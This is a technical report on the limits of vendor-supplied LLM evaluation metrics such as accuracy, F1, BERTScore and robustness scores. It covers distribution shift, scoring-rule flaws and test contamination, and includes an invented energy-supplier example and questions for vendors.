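# Vendor-supplied evaluation metrics and their limits under distribution shift

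## Predefined metrics, test sets and distribution shift

Companies that sell or host AI models also supply ready-made ways to grade them. A metric is a procedure that turns a model's answers into a number. With a predefined metric, the vendor has fixed that procedure, and often the test data too, so the customer only has to choose a model, select a metric such as "accuracy" or "robustness", and read the resulting percentage. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Evaluations*, the product page for the evaluation tools on Amazon's model-hosting service, advertises "predefined metrics including accuracy, robustness, and toxicity". Google Cloud and Microsoft also have metric suites (a vendor's whole set of predefined metrics).

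When a customer runs such a metric on the vendor's data, the percentage describes how the model answered the vendor's questions. A company about to deploy the model needs to know how it will answer questions from the company's own users. Performance on the two sets of questions may be similar or very different, and the company can't tell which from the percentage alone. How well the evidence supports using the percentage to predict performance for those users is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score.

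Much of the appeal of predefined metrics is their low cost. When AWS opened its evaluation service to all customers in 2024, it announced in *Amazon Bedrock model evaluation is now generally available* that customers would pay only for running the model, with no extra charge for scores computed by algorithm. Ratings by the customer's own staff cost a further $0.21 per completed task, or $210 per thousand, plus wages.

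A fixed procedure also makes models comparable. If two models answer the same questions and are marked by the same rule, a gap between their scores comes from their answers, not the marking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, names consistency and scale as the advantages of automatic grading. Running a ready-made test also takes little skill. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that such tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

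The International Network also points out a drawback of this convenience, which is that people who automate their grading tend to end up measuring whatever a machine can score. It is much harder for a program to judge whether a reply would calm an angry customer than to check a date against a stored answer.

### The four parts of a score

Any such percentage depends on the test items, the reference answers or rubric, the scoring rule and the averaging. Changing any of these can change the percentage even when the model stays the same.

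A test set consists of test items, which are the queries the model has to answer, and their correct answers. Developers should keep these items out of the model's training data, because only unseen items can show whether the model has learned general patterns or just memorised answers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with two students. Ellie memorises the answers to past exams, while Irene remembers little but picks up patterns. On an exam of recycled questions, Ellie gets 100% and Irene gets 90%. On fresh questions, Irene may well keep her 90%, while Ellie may freeze.

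A reference answer is the correct answer stored with a test item. In a sample item from AWS, the prompt is "Bobigny is the capitol [sic] of" and the reference answer is "Seine-Saint-Denis", a French department. Many tasks have no single right answer, so evaluators instead use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer must meet.

The scoring rule compares the model's answer with the reference or the rubric. If a model completes the Bobigny sentence with "the department of Seine-Saint-Denis, just outside Paris", an exact-match rule marks the answer wrong, while a rule that only requires the reply to contain the reference answer marks it right. The rule can also be a grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers. The score then depends on how the grader processes the answer and the reference or rubric.

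Averaging many verdicts into one figure involves more choice than it seems to. In an example from Google Cloud, the task is to write a four-sentence, optimistic summary of an article on renewable energy, and the service generates three pass-or-fail tests. The model's response passes two but fails on optimism because its last sentence mentions problems with the electricity grid, so its pass rate is 66.7%. A customer who needs all three conditions met could just as reasonably score that response as zero.

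Two groups of questions can also have the same average score but different patterns of error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) reports that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models' success on the table problems varied more between questions and less between attempts at the same question. A user could therefore learn which table problems not to give the model. This would help less with the logic problems, where the models more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another.

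To show what makes up an average score, an evaluator can divide the test set into slices, which are subgroups of queries scored separately, such as those on one topic or from one group of users. If slice *k* makes up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the test set and the model gets a fraction *a<sub>k</sub>* of it right, the overall score is the sum of *w<sub>k</sub>* × *a<sub>k</sub>* over all slices. Whoever assembled the test set also set these shares, deliberately or not.

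### What the score estimates

Write *x* for a query, *y* for its right answer, *f*(*x*) for the system's answer, and *s* for the verdict of the scoring rule, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On a test set of *n* items the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The *n* items stand for a larger population, namely all the questions that the vendor might have gathered in the same way. Call the distribution of that population *P*. The accuracy that the score estimates is then an expectation, the average over everything *P* could produce:

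$$A_P = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[s(f(x),\,y)\big].$$

*Dive into Deep Learning* makes the same distinction using error instead of accuracy. It adds that the statistics here are simple because nobody adjusts the model to the test set, so the task is just to estimate a mean from a sample. If the model scores 90% on 1,000 randomly chosen items, the usual 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

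NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the set. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

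A customer wants something else again. The deployment distribution, *Q*, is the mix of inputs, and of right answers to them, that the system meets in actual use. The wanted quantity is the same average taken over that mix:

$$A_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[s(f(x),\,y)\big].$$

*A<sub>P</sub>* and *A<sub>Q</sub>* use the same system, scoring rule and averaging, and differ only in the distribution. Adding more test items of the same sort therefore narrows the margin of error around *A<sub>P</sub>* but does not change the difference between *A<sub>P</sub>* and *A<sub>Q</sub>*. Even a correctly computed error bar on a vendor's score does not account for that difference.

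The textbook's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case from its authors' own experience, in which a start-up lost a significant sum of money developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. A test set held back from those samples would not have exposed the problem, because it would have had the same flaw.

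### Input shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a system's test data, *P*(*x*, *y*), and its deployment distribution, *Q*(*x*, *y*). It has two basic forms, which need different remedies.

In input shift, also known as covariate shift, the mix or form of the queries changes but the right answer to each stays the same, so *P*(*x*) ≠ *Q*(*x*) but *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a system trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike anything in the training data.

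In concept shift, the right answer to the same query changes, so *P*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *Q*(*y* | *x*). The textbook's example is the word Americans use for a soft drink, which varies by region. The right answer can also change over time, as the instructions for filing a tax return can from one year to the next.

These definitions follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which aimed to standardize inconsistent terminology. In the older literature, concept shift is more often called "concept drift", though some authors use that term for distribution shift in general. The 2012 survey also quotes a definition of covariate shift under which the right answers do change. The survey compares training data with "test" data, meaning the data the system receives in use. This report compares a vendor's test set with the deployment instead, but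 the same definitions apply.

A company can often detect input shift from its query log alone, by comparing what people ask with what the test set contains. To detect concept shift, somebody has to check again what the right answers are, because the query log doesn't show the change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight and the pictures stay the same, so nobody could notice the change by looking only at the pictures.

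The inputs and their correct answers can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treated this combination as rare and, for the classifiers of the time, impossible to correct. It does not look rare for a system that answers questions from the public, since a change in the law alters the right answers and prompts people to ask about it in the same week.

Input shift shows up clearly in real use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies the English prompts in WildChat, a collection of about a million queries sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It groups them by date, type of user and location, and compares the groups with MAUVE, a statistic that falls towards 0 as two bodies of text grow less alike. The average score was 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between locations, even though all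 the prompts were in English. These results make it hard to assume that one group's questions can represent another's, although the exact figures may not apply to a company's help page, which attracts a narrower range of requests than a free general-purpose chatbot.

The abstract of the same paper reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The authors fine-tuned (trained further) small models on one group's prompts and compared each head-to-head with a model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test, using another language model as the judge. The 73% is the average share of these comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a drop in accuracy.

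### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and robustness is the degree to which answers stay correct when the input changes. Evaluators usually test robustness with a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input that should not change the correct answer. They give the system both versions and check whether the second answer is still correct. A system can be accurate on clearly written questions but much less accurate on messy ones. It can also be consistent without being useful, if it gives the same wrong answer however the question is phrased.

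In comments on NIST's draft guidance, Princeton researchers call accuracy "necessary but insufficient". They draw on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and describe their findings as preliminary.

Vendors' definitions of robustness tend to be broad. AWS's *Create a model evaluation job with Amazon Bedrock* defines it, in effect, as how steadily a model performs under "various types of challenges or perturbations". What this definition covers depends almost entirely on which types are included, as a few variations on the Bobigny item show.

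A user might mistype "Bobigny is the capital of" as "Bobigny is teh captial of", which keeps the words and their order but swaps a few letters. Another might ask, "Which French department has its administrative centre in Bobigny?", a paraphrase with a different structure and almost no words in common with the original. The correct answer to both is Seine-Saint-Denis. But handling typos doesn't show that a system can also handle paraphrases, which must be tested separately.

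Suppose a user writes, "I've just moved to Bobigny. Where do I register my car?" This is a new kind of query with its own right answer. Perturbing the original item could not have produced it, because a perturbation by definition keeps the right answer the same. Even a good robustness score based on perturbations therefore does not cover such questions, and the only way to find out how the system handles them is to collect some and measure its accuracy on them.

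New kinds of query also limit how an existing score can be used. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a deployment-weighted score, which keeps the results for each type of item but replaces the test set's mix of types with the deployment's. The definition assumes input shift alone. It also requires that every type of item in the deployment could have appeared in the test data, because reweighting cannot supply results for a type that never occurs there.

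### A constructed example: the energy supplier's help assistant

The following case and all its figures are invented. An energy supplier plans to put an assistant on its website, built on a model that a vendor hosts. Customers will ask questions in their own words about bills, tariffs (price plans) and payment hardship (being unable to pay what they owe). The assistant will reply without a member of staff reading the answer first.

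The vendor supplies an accuracy metric along with a test set of energy-supply questions. The test set has three slices:

| Slice | A typical question | Share of the vendor's test set | Accuracy | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | "Why is this bill higher than the last one?" | 70% | 95% | 66.50 points |
| Tariffs | "Which plan is cheapest if I charge a car at night?" | 25% | 85% | 21.25 points |
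| Payment hardship | "I can't pay this month. What happens now?" | 5% | 60% | 3.00 points |

Each slice's contribution is its share multiplied by its accuracy. The contributions add up to 90.75%, and the supplier sees only this overall accuracy in the vendor's report.

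## Finding out what a vendor's metric computes

In the constructed example, the energy supplier's 90.75% is the percentage of answers marked right. A vendor can also use "accuracy" to mean how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, or how similar another model rates the two texts. A score of 90.75% from either method would not mean that nine answers in ten are right. The supplier therefore has to find out what the vendor calculated before it can judge whether the result applies to its own customers.

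For each metric it needs to know:

- the test items and their reference answers, along with the prompt template (the fixed instructions placed around each query)
- the scoring rule
- the perturbations, if the metric is about robustness
- the number of items in the sample
- the language of the items
- the direction, meaning whether a high number is good or bad
- the version of the metric and of its data

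The customer can start with the vendor's help page, but help pages often state a formula loosely or leave it out. If the vendor has published a paper or the source code, the customer should read those as well. It also helps to calculate the score of one sample answer by hand, because some mistakes in documentation are only noticeable that way.

Amazon is a good case to practise on because it has published help pages, a paper and code for one family of metrics. Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, describe an open-source library that AWS has integrated into Bedrock and into SageMaker, its platform for building and hosting models. Bedrock and the library differ in some details, so a formula in the paper is good evidence of what Bedrock runs, but not proof.

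### What Bedrock means by accuracy

A Bedrock customer picks one of four task types, and the meaning of "accuracy" and "robustness" depends on the choice. The table is based on AWS's *Model evaluation task types in Amazon Bedrock*.

| Task type | "Accuracy" | Built-in data for accuracy | "Robustness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text generation | Real world knowledge score | T-REx | Word error rate |
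| Question answering | Word-level F1 | BoolQ, NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA | Change in F1 |
| Summarisation | BERTScore | Gigaword | Change in BERTScore |
| Classification | Share of correct labels | Women's E-Commerce Clothing Reviews | Change in that share |

The real world knowledge score and the classification score are based on yes-or-no verdicts. F1 and BERTScore measure degrees of similarity, so an average of 0.9 on either could come from a model that gets every answer nearly right or one that gets most answers perfect and a few badly wrong.

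T-REx is a collection of facts from Wikipedia. Schwöbel and colleagues turned part of it into about 32,000 unfinished sentences in 15 categories, including capitals, film directors and river tributaries. The model completes each sentence, and its reply scores 1 if it contains the expected answer anywhere, regardless of capitalization. For "Berlin is the capital of", the continuation "Germany, and is also its most populous city" scores 1.

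This rule ignores everything else in the reply, so a model that completed the earlier sentence about Bobigny with "Val-d'Oise, not Seine-Saint-Denis" would be wrong and still score 1. As the paper states it, the rule also matches a run of letters rather than a whole word, so "Nigeria" would pass as the answer to "Niamey is the capital of", where the right answer is Niger. A correct reply in an unexpected form, such as "department 93" for Bobigny, would fail. Schwöbel and colleagues point out that the stored answers may also be out of date or wrong, because they come from Wikipedia.

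*Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's guide to reading Bedrock's reports, states that a high score on this test "indicates that your model is being accurate". For the energy supplier, a high score would indicate that the model knows a lot about geography and film history, but none of the test's categories concern bills.

### Word-level F1

For question answering, Bedrock uses F1, which combines two fractions. Precision, *p*, is the share of words in the reply that also appear in the reference answer. Recall, *r*, is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the reply. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

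$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

Schwöbel and colleagues calculate F1 for a question about where the world's largest ice sheet is. The reference answer is "Antarctic" and the model replies "the Antarctic". One of the reply's two words is in the reference, so precision is 1/2. The reply contains the whole reference, so recall is 1, and F1 is 2/3.

As of September 2025, the guide to Bedrock's reports defined F1 differently, as precision divided by recall, which gives 1/2 for the same reply. AWS may have corrected this since. The formula cannot be right, because it can give values outside the range of 0 to 1 that the guide states for F1. A reply consisting of one word from a two-word reference has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 would be 2. The formula would also give a perfect score of 1 to a reply whose precision and recall were both 0.1.

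Other AWS pages differ from the guide. *Accuracy*, a SageMaker help page, defines F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Model evaluation results* calls F1 a "geometric average" of the two, but its worked example combines 0.27 and 0.47 into 0.34, which is the harmonic mean (the geometric mean would be 0.36). So the software almost certainly calculates the harmonic mean.

Even the paper's own example contains a mistake. Schwöbel and colleagues state that the library removes articles and punctuation before it compares the words, so "The Antarctic" should become "Antarctic" and score 1, not 2/3. The same two-word reply scores 1/2, 2/3 or 1 depending on which piece of documentation a customer follows, and the customer can find out which score the library gives only by reading the code or doing a trial run.

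A bigger problem than these discrepancies is that F1, even when it works as intended, penalizes correct answers for extra words. In one of AWS's examples, a model correctly answers a question about the release date of the film *Inception* in its first sentence, then goes on to ask and answer questions of its own. Recall is 1.0, precision is 0.11, and F1 is 0.19. For wordy models, AWS advises looking at recall, which doesn't penalize extra words.

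Recall can also mislead, because a reply can get full marks for containing the right word even if it doesn't answer the question. When Schwöbel and colleagues compared seven models, three had high recall but much lower scores on everything else. The researchers read the outputs to find out why. The prompt template for yes-or-no questions told models that valid answers were "True" or "False". Two of the three models tended to repeat the prompt, and the third often replied "False True". These replies always included the right word, so they got full marks for recall.

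F1 also depends on the reply using the same words as the reference. The stored answer to the question of who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo is "the Imperial Family". Schwöbel and colleagues consider "The Emperor of Japan" valid too, but its F1 is 0 because it shares no words with the stored answer apart from "the". They add that most questions in the built-in data have unambiguous answers, such as the name of a person or a country, so the problem is less serious for those questions.

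It would be serious for the energy supplier. Suppose, in the constructed example, that a customer asks whether changing tariff costs anything, and the reference answer is "You do not have to pay a fee".

| Reply | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You do have to pay a fee" | No | 1 | 6/7 | 0.92 |
| "No, switching is free" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong reply lacks only the word "not", and F1 gives that word the same weight as any other. An assistant that writes in its own words could therefore give better answers than its competitors and still get a lower "accuracy" score.

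### BERTScore

BERTScore is meant to recognize when a reply says the same thing as the reference in different words. A second language model converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the metric measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. Two sentences can therefore score highly with few words in common.

Schwöbel and colleagues test this on a text about the weather, with the reference summary "It is fall". BERTScore gives 0.98 to "It is autumn", which means the same, and 0.93 to "It is summer", which is wrong. The order is right, but a customer who saw 0.93 in a report would be unlikely to guess that the summary could name the wrong season. METEOR, an older measure that uses a list of synonyms, separates the two much more clearly, at 0.99 and 0.64. The fmeval library computes both metrics, but Bedrock's table lists only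 BERTScore for summarisation.

AWS warns on its accuracy page that BERTScore may be unreliable for short texts when a single important word changes. Many help desk replies are short and contain one important word or number, such as a date or a price.

The meaning of a summarisation score also depends on which data the vendor used. Bedrock's built-in dataset, Gigaword, consists of news headlines, according to AWS's *Text summarization for model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock*. The fmeval paper uses government reports averaging more than 9,000 words, with reference summaries averaging 553 words. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other, though both results are reported as summarisation accuracy.

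Classification is the simplest case. The model might read a clothing review and predict whether the customer recommends the item, and accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Even here, the software first has to find a label in the model's reply. In fmeval, "The answer is 3." counts as 3, but a model that writes "negative" where the label is 0 gets no credit unless the user supplies a different way to extract the label.

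### How AWS perturbs a question

The fmeval paper lists three kinds of perturbation for robustness: typos from hitting a neighbouring key, random capital letters, and spaces added or removed at random. AWS's guide to Bedrock's reports lists the same three, plus converting the text to lower case and writing numbers as words. Bedrock makes about five altered versions of each prompt.

Applied to an invented question for the energy supplier, "Why did I get 2 bills in March?", they would produce something like this:

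| Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyboard typo | Why did I get 2 bikls in March? |
| Random capitals | WHy did I gEt 2 bills in MaRch? |
| Random spaces | Why di d I get2 bills in March? |
| Lower case | why did i get 2 bills in march? |
| Number as word | Why did I get two bills in March? |

None of these five changes is a paraphrase. A customer might well write, "How come you've billed me twice in March?", and no combination of the changes would produce that from the original question. AWS calls its metric "semantic robustness" because the changes preserve the meaning, but a buyer could easily think the metric tests different ways of saying the same thing.

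### The robustness formula

Let *s* be the score of the model's answer to the original question, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the score of its answer to the *i*-th of *m* perturbed versions. For every task except open-ended generation, Schwöbel and colleagues define the change in performance as

$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |s - s_i|.$$

The library then averages this over the questions. A low value is good because it means the perturbations made little difference. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference. The consequences are easiest to see with one question, five perturbed versions, and a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

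| Behaviour | *s* | Scores on the five versions | Δ*s* | Accuracy on the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Right, then two losses | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Wrong, then two gains | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 40% |

A model that is always wrong gets 0, the best possible value, because it has no correct answers to lose. A typo that helps the model counts as much as one that harms it.

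Both effects appear in a sample report that Schwöbel and colleagues reproduce for one of their seven models. On NaturalQuestions, the model's exact-match score (the share of replies identical to the reference) was 0.0, and so was the change under perturbation. On BoolQ, the score was also 0.0, but the change was 0.004. The paper describes the measure as a performance drop, but a score of zero can't fall, so this change must have come entirely from perturbed questions that the model answered better than the originals.

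Bedrock reports the change as a percentage of the original score. For question answering, the guide's formula is (ΔF1 / F1) × 100. Dividing by the original score is an improvement because it makes weak models look worse, but if a model is always wrong, the formula divides zero by zero. The guide doesn't specify what Bedrock reports in that case, or whether it divides for each question or only after averaging.

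The same change can look very different as an absolute figure and as a relative one. On BoolQ, the model in the sample report had an original F1 of about 0.075 and a change of about 0.096. That looks small as an absolute change, but it is 128% of the original score. For a model with an original F1 of 0.9, the same absolute change would be about 11%.

With BERTScore, the percentage change can be misleadingly small. If a typo in the source text made a model change its summary from "It is autumn" to "It is summer", the score would fall from 0.98 to 0.93. The robustness metric would show a change of about 5%, although the summary went from right to wrong. For any of these metrics, a customer learns more from the accuracy on both the original and the perturbed questions than from the difference alone.

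### Word error rate

Open-ended generation has no accuracy score to compare, so AWS compares the model's two replies with each other using word error rate, where lower is again better. This rate is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the first text into the second, divided by the number of words in the first. Turning "this is a cat" into "this is a dog" takes one replacement in four words, so the rate is 0.25.

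The measure suits speech recognition, where a transcript should match the speaker's words exactly. A chatbot, however, can give the same advice in many ways. In the constructed example, suppose the assistant answers a question about payment with "You can pay by card", and a typo in the question changes its reply.

| Reply after the typo | Same meaning? | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Card payments are accepted" | Yes | 1.0 |
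| "You cannot pay by card" | No | 0.2 |

The harmless rewording has five times the word error rate of the reversal. An assistant that answered every question with the same useless sentence would have a word error rate of 0.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce differently worded replies. A customer should ask how the metric separates this variation from the effect of a perturbation such as a typo.

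### Sample size, language and version

A built-in dataset may hold tens of thousands of questions, but the score usually comes from a small sample. According to AWS's *Create an automatic model evaluation job in Studio*, SageMaker's default is 100 records for most tasks and 300 for factual knowledge, and customers can change it only by using the fmeval library directly. If a model gets 90 of 100 random questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. Schwöbel and colleagues also used 100 questions from each dataset to compare seven models in what they call a "toy experiment" to illustrate the library.

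Their built-in data are only in English. Customers can supply questions in other languages, but some of the scoring rules won't work for them. METEOR, for example, relies on lists of English synonyms and word endings.

In the default question-answering test, the model has to answer from memory. A company assistant would more often work from documents that the software places in the prompt, such as a current price list. Adding a reference text to each question improved performance by 15.6% on average, though one of the models was an exception. A score from the default test may therefore understate how well a system does when given the right document, and it does not measure whether the system will find that document.

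Metrics change with the products they belong to. AWS closed SageMaker Clarify, the service through which SageMaker customers ran these evaluations, to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* names Bedrock Evaluations as a replacement and notes that the fmeval library still works on its own. But Bedrock uses a different list of perturbations and expresses the change in score differently. A company whose robustness figure jumps after it moves from Clarify to Bedrock should check the formula before attributing the jump to the model.

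### Suites that include paraphrases or synonyms

Some vendors test more than typos. LatticeFlow's *Text Robustness*, an evaluation for chatbots, also uses paraphrases and changes of case. The score is the share of replies that keep the same meaning when the question is altered, so higher is better. This avoids the problem with word error rate, since a harmless rewording should not count against the model. But it measures only consistency, so consistently wrong answers would also score well. A customer should ask for the paraphrase results separately, because good results on typos could hide poor ones on paraphrases in a combined figure.

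The *Perturbations* documentation page for H2O Eval Studio, a testing product from H2O.ai, lists six perturbations: random characters, keyboard typos, commas, word swaps, synonyms and antonyms. Replacing a word with a synonym is closer to paraphrasing than adding a typo is, but it keeps the sentence's structure. Antonyms don't fit H2O's general rule that a model is not robust if its output changes significantly. If "Which plan is cheapest?" becomes "Which plan is dearest?", the answer should change. Replacing a word with its antonym is therefore not a perturbation by the definition used so far, and a customer who includes antonyms has to treat a changed answer as the desired result.

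The direction of a score also needs checking, as IBM's suite shows. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* defines the score as the number of perturbations, such as paraphrases, that change the model's response, divided by the total number of perturbations. By that formula a perfectly stable model gets 0, yet the same page says that a score near 1 means the model is robust. IBM's *Metrics computation with the Python SDK* also treats a higher score as more stable. The formula on the page is probably the wrong way round, and the software probably counts unchanged responses. A customer can check by running the metric on a dummy system that returns the same sentence whatever the question. That system is perfectly stable, so its score marks the good end of the scale.

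IBM's metric samples five records by default, though users can raise the number when they set it up. If perturbations would change a model's answer to one question in ten, a random sample of five questions would include none of those about 59% of the time, and the model would look perfectly stable.

### Suites that use grader models

Google Cloud and Microsoft rely more on grader models. Google's service writes a separate rubric of tests for each prompt, and a grader model decides whether the reply passes each test. The tests can fit the task closely, and a reply doesn't have to share any words with a stored answer. But the overall pass rate combines different criteria for different prompts, so the customer has to read many of the rubrics to know what it means. A comparison between two models should use the same tests for both.

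Many of Microsoft's built-in evaluators also use a grader model, with fixed instructions for judging one quality of a reply, such as its relevance. These instructions are the closest thing to a formula, and a customer should read them as carefully as one. Bedrock also has built-in metrics that use a grader model, as AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* explains.

A competent grader would recognise that "No, switching is free" and "You do not have to pay a fee" mean the same, although F1 scores the pair 0. But nobody can recalculate the grader's verdict by hand, so the company has to compare a sample of verdicts with human judgement to find out how far to trust them.

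### Using the vendor's tools on other data

Customers of all these vendors can go beyond the ready-made tests. In Bedrock, they can use their own prompts and, for evaluations with a grader model, define their own metrics. The AWS *fmeval* repository has instructions for using other datasets, changing the default settings and writing new scoring rules. AWS also advises customers to compare several metrics and read samples of the output, which is how Schwöbel and colleagues caught the models that answered "False True".

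The energy supplier would need to change the scoring rule as well as the data. If it loaded its own questions into Bedrock and kept F1, the test would cover bills and tariffs, but the reply with the missing "not" would still score 0.92.

### Questions to put to a vendor

A customer can put these questions to any vendor before relying on a score:

1. Where did the test questions and reference answers come from, how old are they, and may we read them?
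2. What prompt template did you use, and did the model answer from memory or from documents?
3. What exact rule turns one answer into a score? Can you show us the calculation for a right answer, a wrong one, and a right one in unexpected words?
4. Is the overall figure a share of correct answers or an average degree of similarity, and can we see it broken down by topic?
5. If a grader model does the scoring, which model and version is it, and what instructions does it follow?
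6. Which perturbations does the robustness metric use? Do they include paraphrases, and are there separate results for those?
7. Does the robustness metric compare each new answer with the reference or with the model's own earlier answer?
8. What was the accuracy before and after the perturbations, and do improvements count as changes?
9. Is a high score good or bad, and what would a system get if it gave the same wrong answer to every question?
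10. How many questions did the score come from, how did you choose them, and how much does it vary when you repeat the test without changing anything?
11. Which languages do the questions cover, and does the scoring rule work in ours?
12. Which versions of the metric, the data and the model produced this score, and what has changed since?
13. Can we run the same test with our own questions, reference answers and scoring rule?

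## How a good score can miss failures in deployment

Suppose the vendor in the constructed example answers all of the energy supplier's questions reassuringly. The 90.75% is the share of answers that were right, the scoring rule is sound, and the test set is large. Once real customers start using the assistant, it could still make more than twice as many mistakes as that figure implies.

### A different mix of queries

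Most of the vendor's test questions are about billing. When the supplier runs a trial on its website, people having trouble with their payments send a quarter of the queries, compared with a twentieth in the vendor's test. We assume for now that the assistant does exactly as well on each type of query as it did in that test.

| Slice | Accuracy | Vendor's share | Live share | Contribution to live accuracy |
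|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 95% | 70% | 40% | 38.00 points |
| Tariffs | 85% | 25% | 35% | 29.75 points |
| Payment hardship | 60% | 5% | 25% | 15.00 points |

Live accuracy is 82.75%, eight points below the vendor's figure, and the number of wrong answers per hundred queries has gone from about 9 to about 17. The model hasn't changed at all. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is slice *k*'s share of live queries, and *w<sub>k</sub>* and *a<sub>k</sub>* are its test-set share and accuracy as before, the difference is

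$$A_Q - A_P = \sum_k (q_k - w_k)\,a_k.$$

Every percentage point of traffic that moves from billing to hardship lowers overall accuracy by 0.35 points, because the assistant is 35 points less accurate on hardship than on billing. If it were equally accurate on all three topics, a change in the mix wouldn't affect overall accuracy.

The weak slice has so little weight in the vendor's overall figure that poor results on it barely change the figure. A worse product can therefore look like an upgrade. Suppose the vendor releases a new version that gets 97% on billing and only 40% on hardship. Its score on the vendor's test set rises from 90.75% to 91.15%, while its accuracy on the live mix falls from 82.75% to 78.55%.

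An average also gives every mistake the same weight. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) contrasts a coding assistant that misspells a command with one that deletes a company's live database. Similarly, a customer of the supplier who gets bad advice about an unpaid bill may lose much more than one who gets a muddled explanation of a standing charge.

### What reweighting by slice can repair

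If the vendor discloses its results by slice, the supplier can calculate the 82.75% without testing the model again, by weighting each slice's result by its share of the live queries in the supplier's log. This fully corrects for a change in the mix of queries, as long as the accuracy on each slice stays the same in deployment.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. Suppose 50 of the vendor's 1,000 test items are about payment hardship. If those 50 are a random sample, an accuracy of 60% on them has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. This uncertainty hardly affects the vendor's overall figure, where those items count for 5%. When they count for 25%, the margin around the overall figure grows from under two points to nearly four. The vendor can shrink it most efficiently by adding hardship questions rather than questions of every kind.

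The slices can also be too broad. Suppose half the vendor's tariff questions are about flat rates, where the assistant gets 95%, and half are about cheaper night rates, where it gets 75%, which averages to the 85% in the table. If four in five of the supplier's tariff queries concern night rates, the real accuracy on that slice is 79%, but a calculation with only three slices will still use 85%. Splitting the slice fixes this as long as each part has enough items to measure accuracy.

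A topic missing from the test set leaves a gap that reweighting can't fill. Suppose that 10% of live queries come from people who are moving house, which the vendor never asked about, and that the other three topics keep their proportions within the remaining 90%. Overall accuracy is then

$$0.9 \times 82.75\% + 0.1 \times a,$$

where *a* is the unknown accuracy on house moves. The result could be anywhere from 74.5% to 84.5% until the supplier tests the assistant on some questions about moving house.

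### Changed right answers

Now the supplier changes its tariffs. The assistant keeps giving some of the old prices, and its accuracy on tariff questions drops from 85% to 70%. On the live mix (leaving house moves aside), tariff questions now contribute 24.5 points instead of 29.75, so overall accuracy falls to 77.5%.

If the supplier runs the vendor's test again, it will get 90.75% again, because the reference answers are as out of date as the assistant. Reweighting that result gives 82.75%, which is also wrong. If the supplier adds the new price list to the prompt and the assistant starts to quote it correctly, the score can even fall, because those replies won't match the old reference answers. Somebody who knows the new tariffs has to rewrite the reference answers.

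Public test sets have this problem too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used sets of factual questions and found that a considerable portion of the items were out of date. Those items are outdated for any model tested, but the paper's experiments covered mainly open models and left out the larger and reasoning models, so they can't show how much outdated answers distort the scores of the models that companies now buy.

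### Test items seen in training

A model that saw the test questions during training may recall the answers. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* calls this perhaps the most fundamental limitation of existing benchmarks. The effect is hard to measure because developers seldom publish their training data. If the assistant had memorised a fifth of the vendor's items and got them all right, a score of 90.75% would mean 88.4% on the rest. If it had memorised half, it would mean 81.5%.

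A customer can check for this by writing new questions on the same topics and comparing the results slice by slice. A much lower score on the new billing questions than on the vendor's would be a warning sign, though not proof, since the new questions may be harder. Changing a few words in the vendor's questions is a poor substitute for writing new ones, because close paraphrases of test items in the training data can also inflate scores, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

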